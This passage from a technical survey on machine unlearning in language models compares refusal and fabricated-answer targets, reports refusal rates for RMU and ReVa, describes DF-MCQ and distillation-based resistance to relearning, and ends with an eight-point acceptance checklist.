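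Yuan and colleagues object to imitating the retrained model because a person who asked for deletion may have to correct the model's falsehoods in public. Gu and colleagues go further. They define a fabricated substitute as dishonest and require the model to keep refusing after a follow-up question. As an example of the danger, they cite a model unlearned with RMU that made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks.

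Few methods meet their standard. The table shows how often models refused questions on hazardous biology, in percent.

| Method | Refused at first | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| ME+GD (maximum entropy) | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RMU, then training to refuse | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |

The paper's own method, ReVa, moves the model's internal state on forget texts toward its state when it refuses. The ME+GD row is the most relevant to the choice of target, because training toward a uniform target did not teach the model to say that it was uncertain.

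Training a model to refuse has drawbacks too. When Yuan and colleagues tested forgetting of information about real people, two refusal-training methods reduced the model's utility on people it should still know from 0.61 to zero. Adding a loss that makes refusals less likely on questions the model should still answer kept utility at 0.53. A refusal may also hide knowledge the model still has. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained to say "I don't know" often still chose the correct option in multiple-choice questions.

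The two sides apply different standards, and no model can fully satisfy both, because the retrained model itself invents answers. Invented answers are the expected result in research on whether unlearning approximates retraining, but they are a defect in a public service that answers questions about real people or medicines, where the developer should aim for refusals. In both cases, the test for remaining knowledge has to be separate from the judgement of the answer's form.

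### Removal or concealment

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) makes a related distinction between removing a fact and hiding it among others. Many methods train a model on false or distracting statements about a person, which adds knowledge and may leave the true fact in the weights. A pseudo-target that moves most of the probability from the right town to one wrong town carries the same risk.

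The study's own method, DF-MCQ, generates multiple-choice questions about the person and trains the model to give every option equal probability. With four options, each target is 0.25, so neither the most nor the least likely option reveals the correct answer. DF-MCQ also trains on an equal number of questions about other people, with the original model's probabilities as targets, to keep the model from spreading probability evenly on every question. The uniform target covers only a few plausible answers instead of the whole vocabulary, which avoids training the model toward nonsense.

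A model can give flat outputs on unwanted material and still retain it. The strongest evidence comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, which trained a model to imitate another that had never learned the material, so the target was exactly right. The outputs changed as intended, but a few steps of fine-tuning brought the ability back. Better pseudo-targets therefore can't prevent relearning on their own, because a model can match the target's outputs while its weights still allow the ability to be recovered quickly.

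Using a randomly initialised model as the student helped. It learned the visible behaviour from the unlearned model's outputs without picking up most of the hidden ability, and relearning became much slower. A version that needs less compute starts from a copy of the unlearned model whose weights have been partly replaced by noise. More noise makes the model more resistant to relearning, but restoring its general abilities then takes more training.

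At its strongest setting, this version was as resistant as a model retrained on filtered data and took 60 to 80% as much compute. Llama 2 7B originally took 184,000 GPU-hours to train, so the same proportion would be about 110,000 to 147,000 GPU-hours, whereas an UNDIAL run takes under three. The method makes sense when people will have the weights and a strong reason to attack them, but that much compute is hard to justify for a hosted model that only has to stop reciting a news article.

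### An acceptance checklist

The practitioner sets the limits before training, using a retrained model where there is one and unseen texts or invented facts otherwise.

1. **Direct recall:** copying and question scores are close to the reference, neither above nor far below it.
2. **Relearning:** after fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set, the score on the other nine tenths rises no faster than the reference model's.
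3. **Membership:** two different attacks have about the same AUC as on the reference model.
4. **Other routes:** rephrased, reversed and one-step questions, 100 sampled answers and forced openings reveal no more than they do with the reference model.
5. **Multiple choice:** with shuffled options, the correct one is neither the most nor the least likely more often than chance.
6. **Unrelated text:** words from the forget set keep their usual probabilities.
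7. **Form of the answer:** the shares of false answers, refusals and gibberish suit the intended use, and refusals survive a second question.
8. **Retained ability:** neighbouring facts, general knowledge and text quality stay within the agreed loss.
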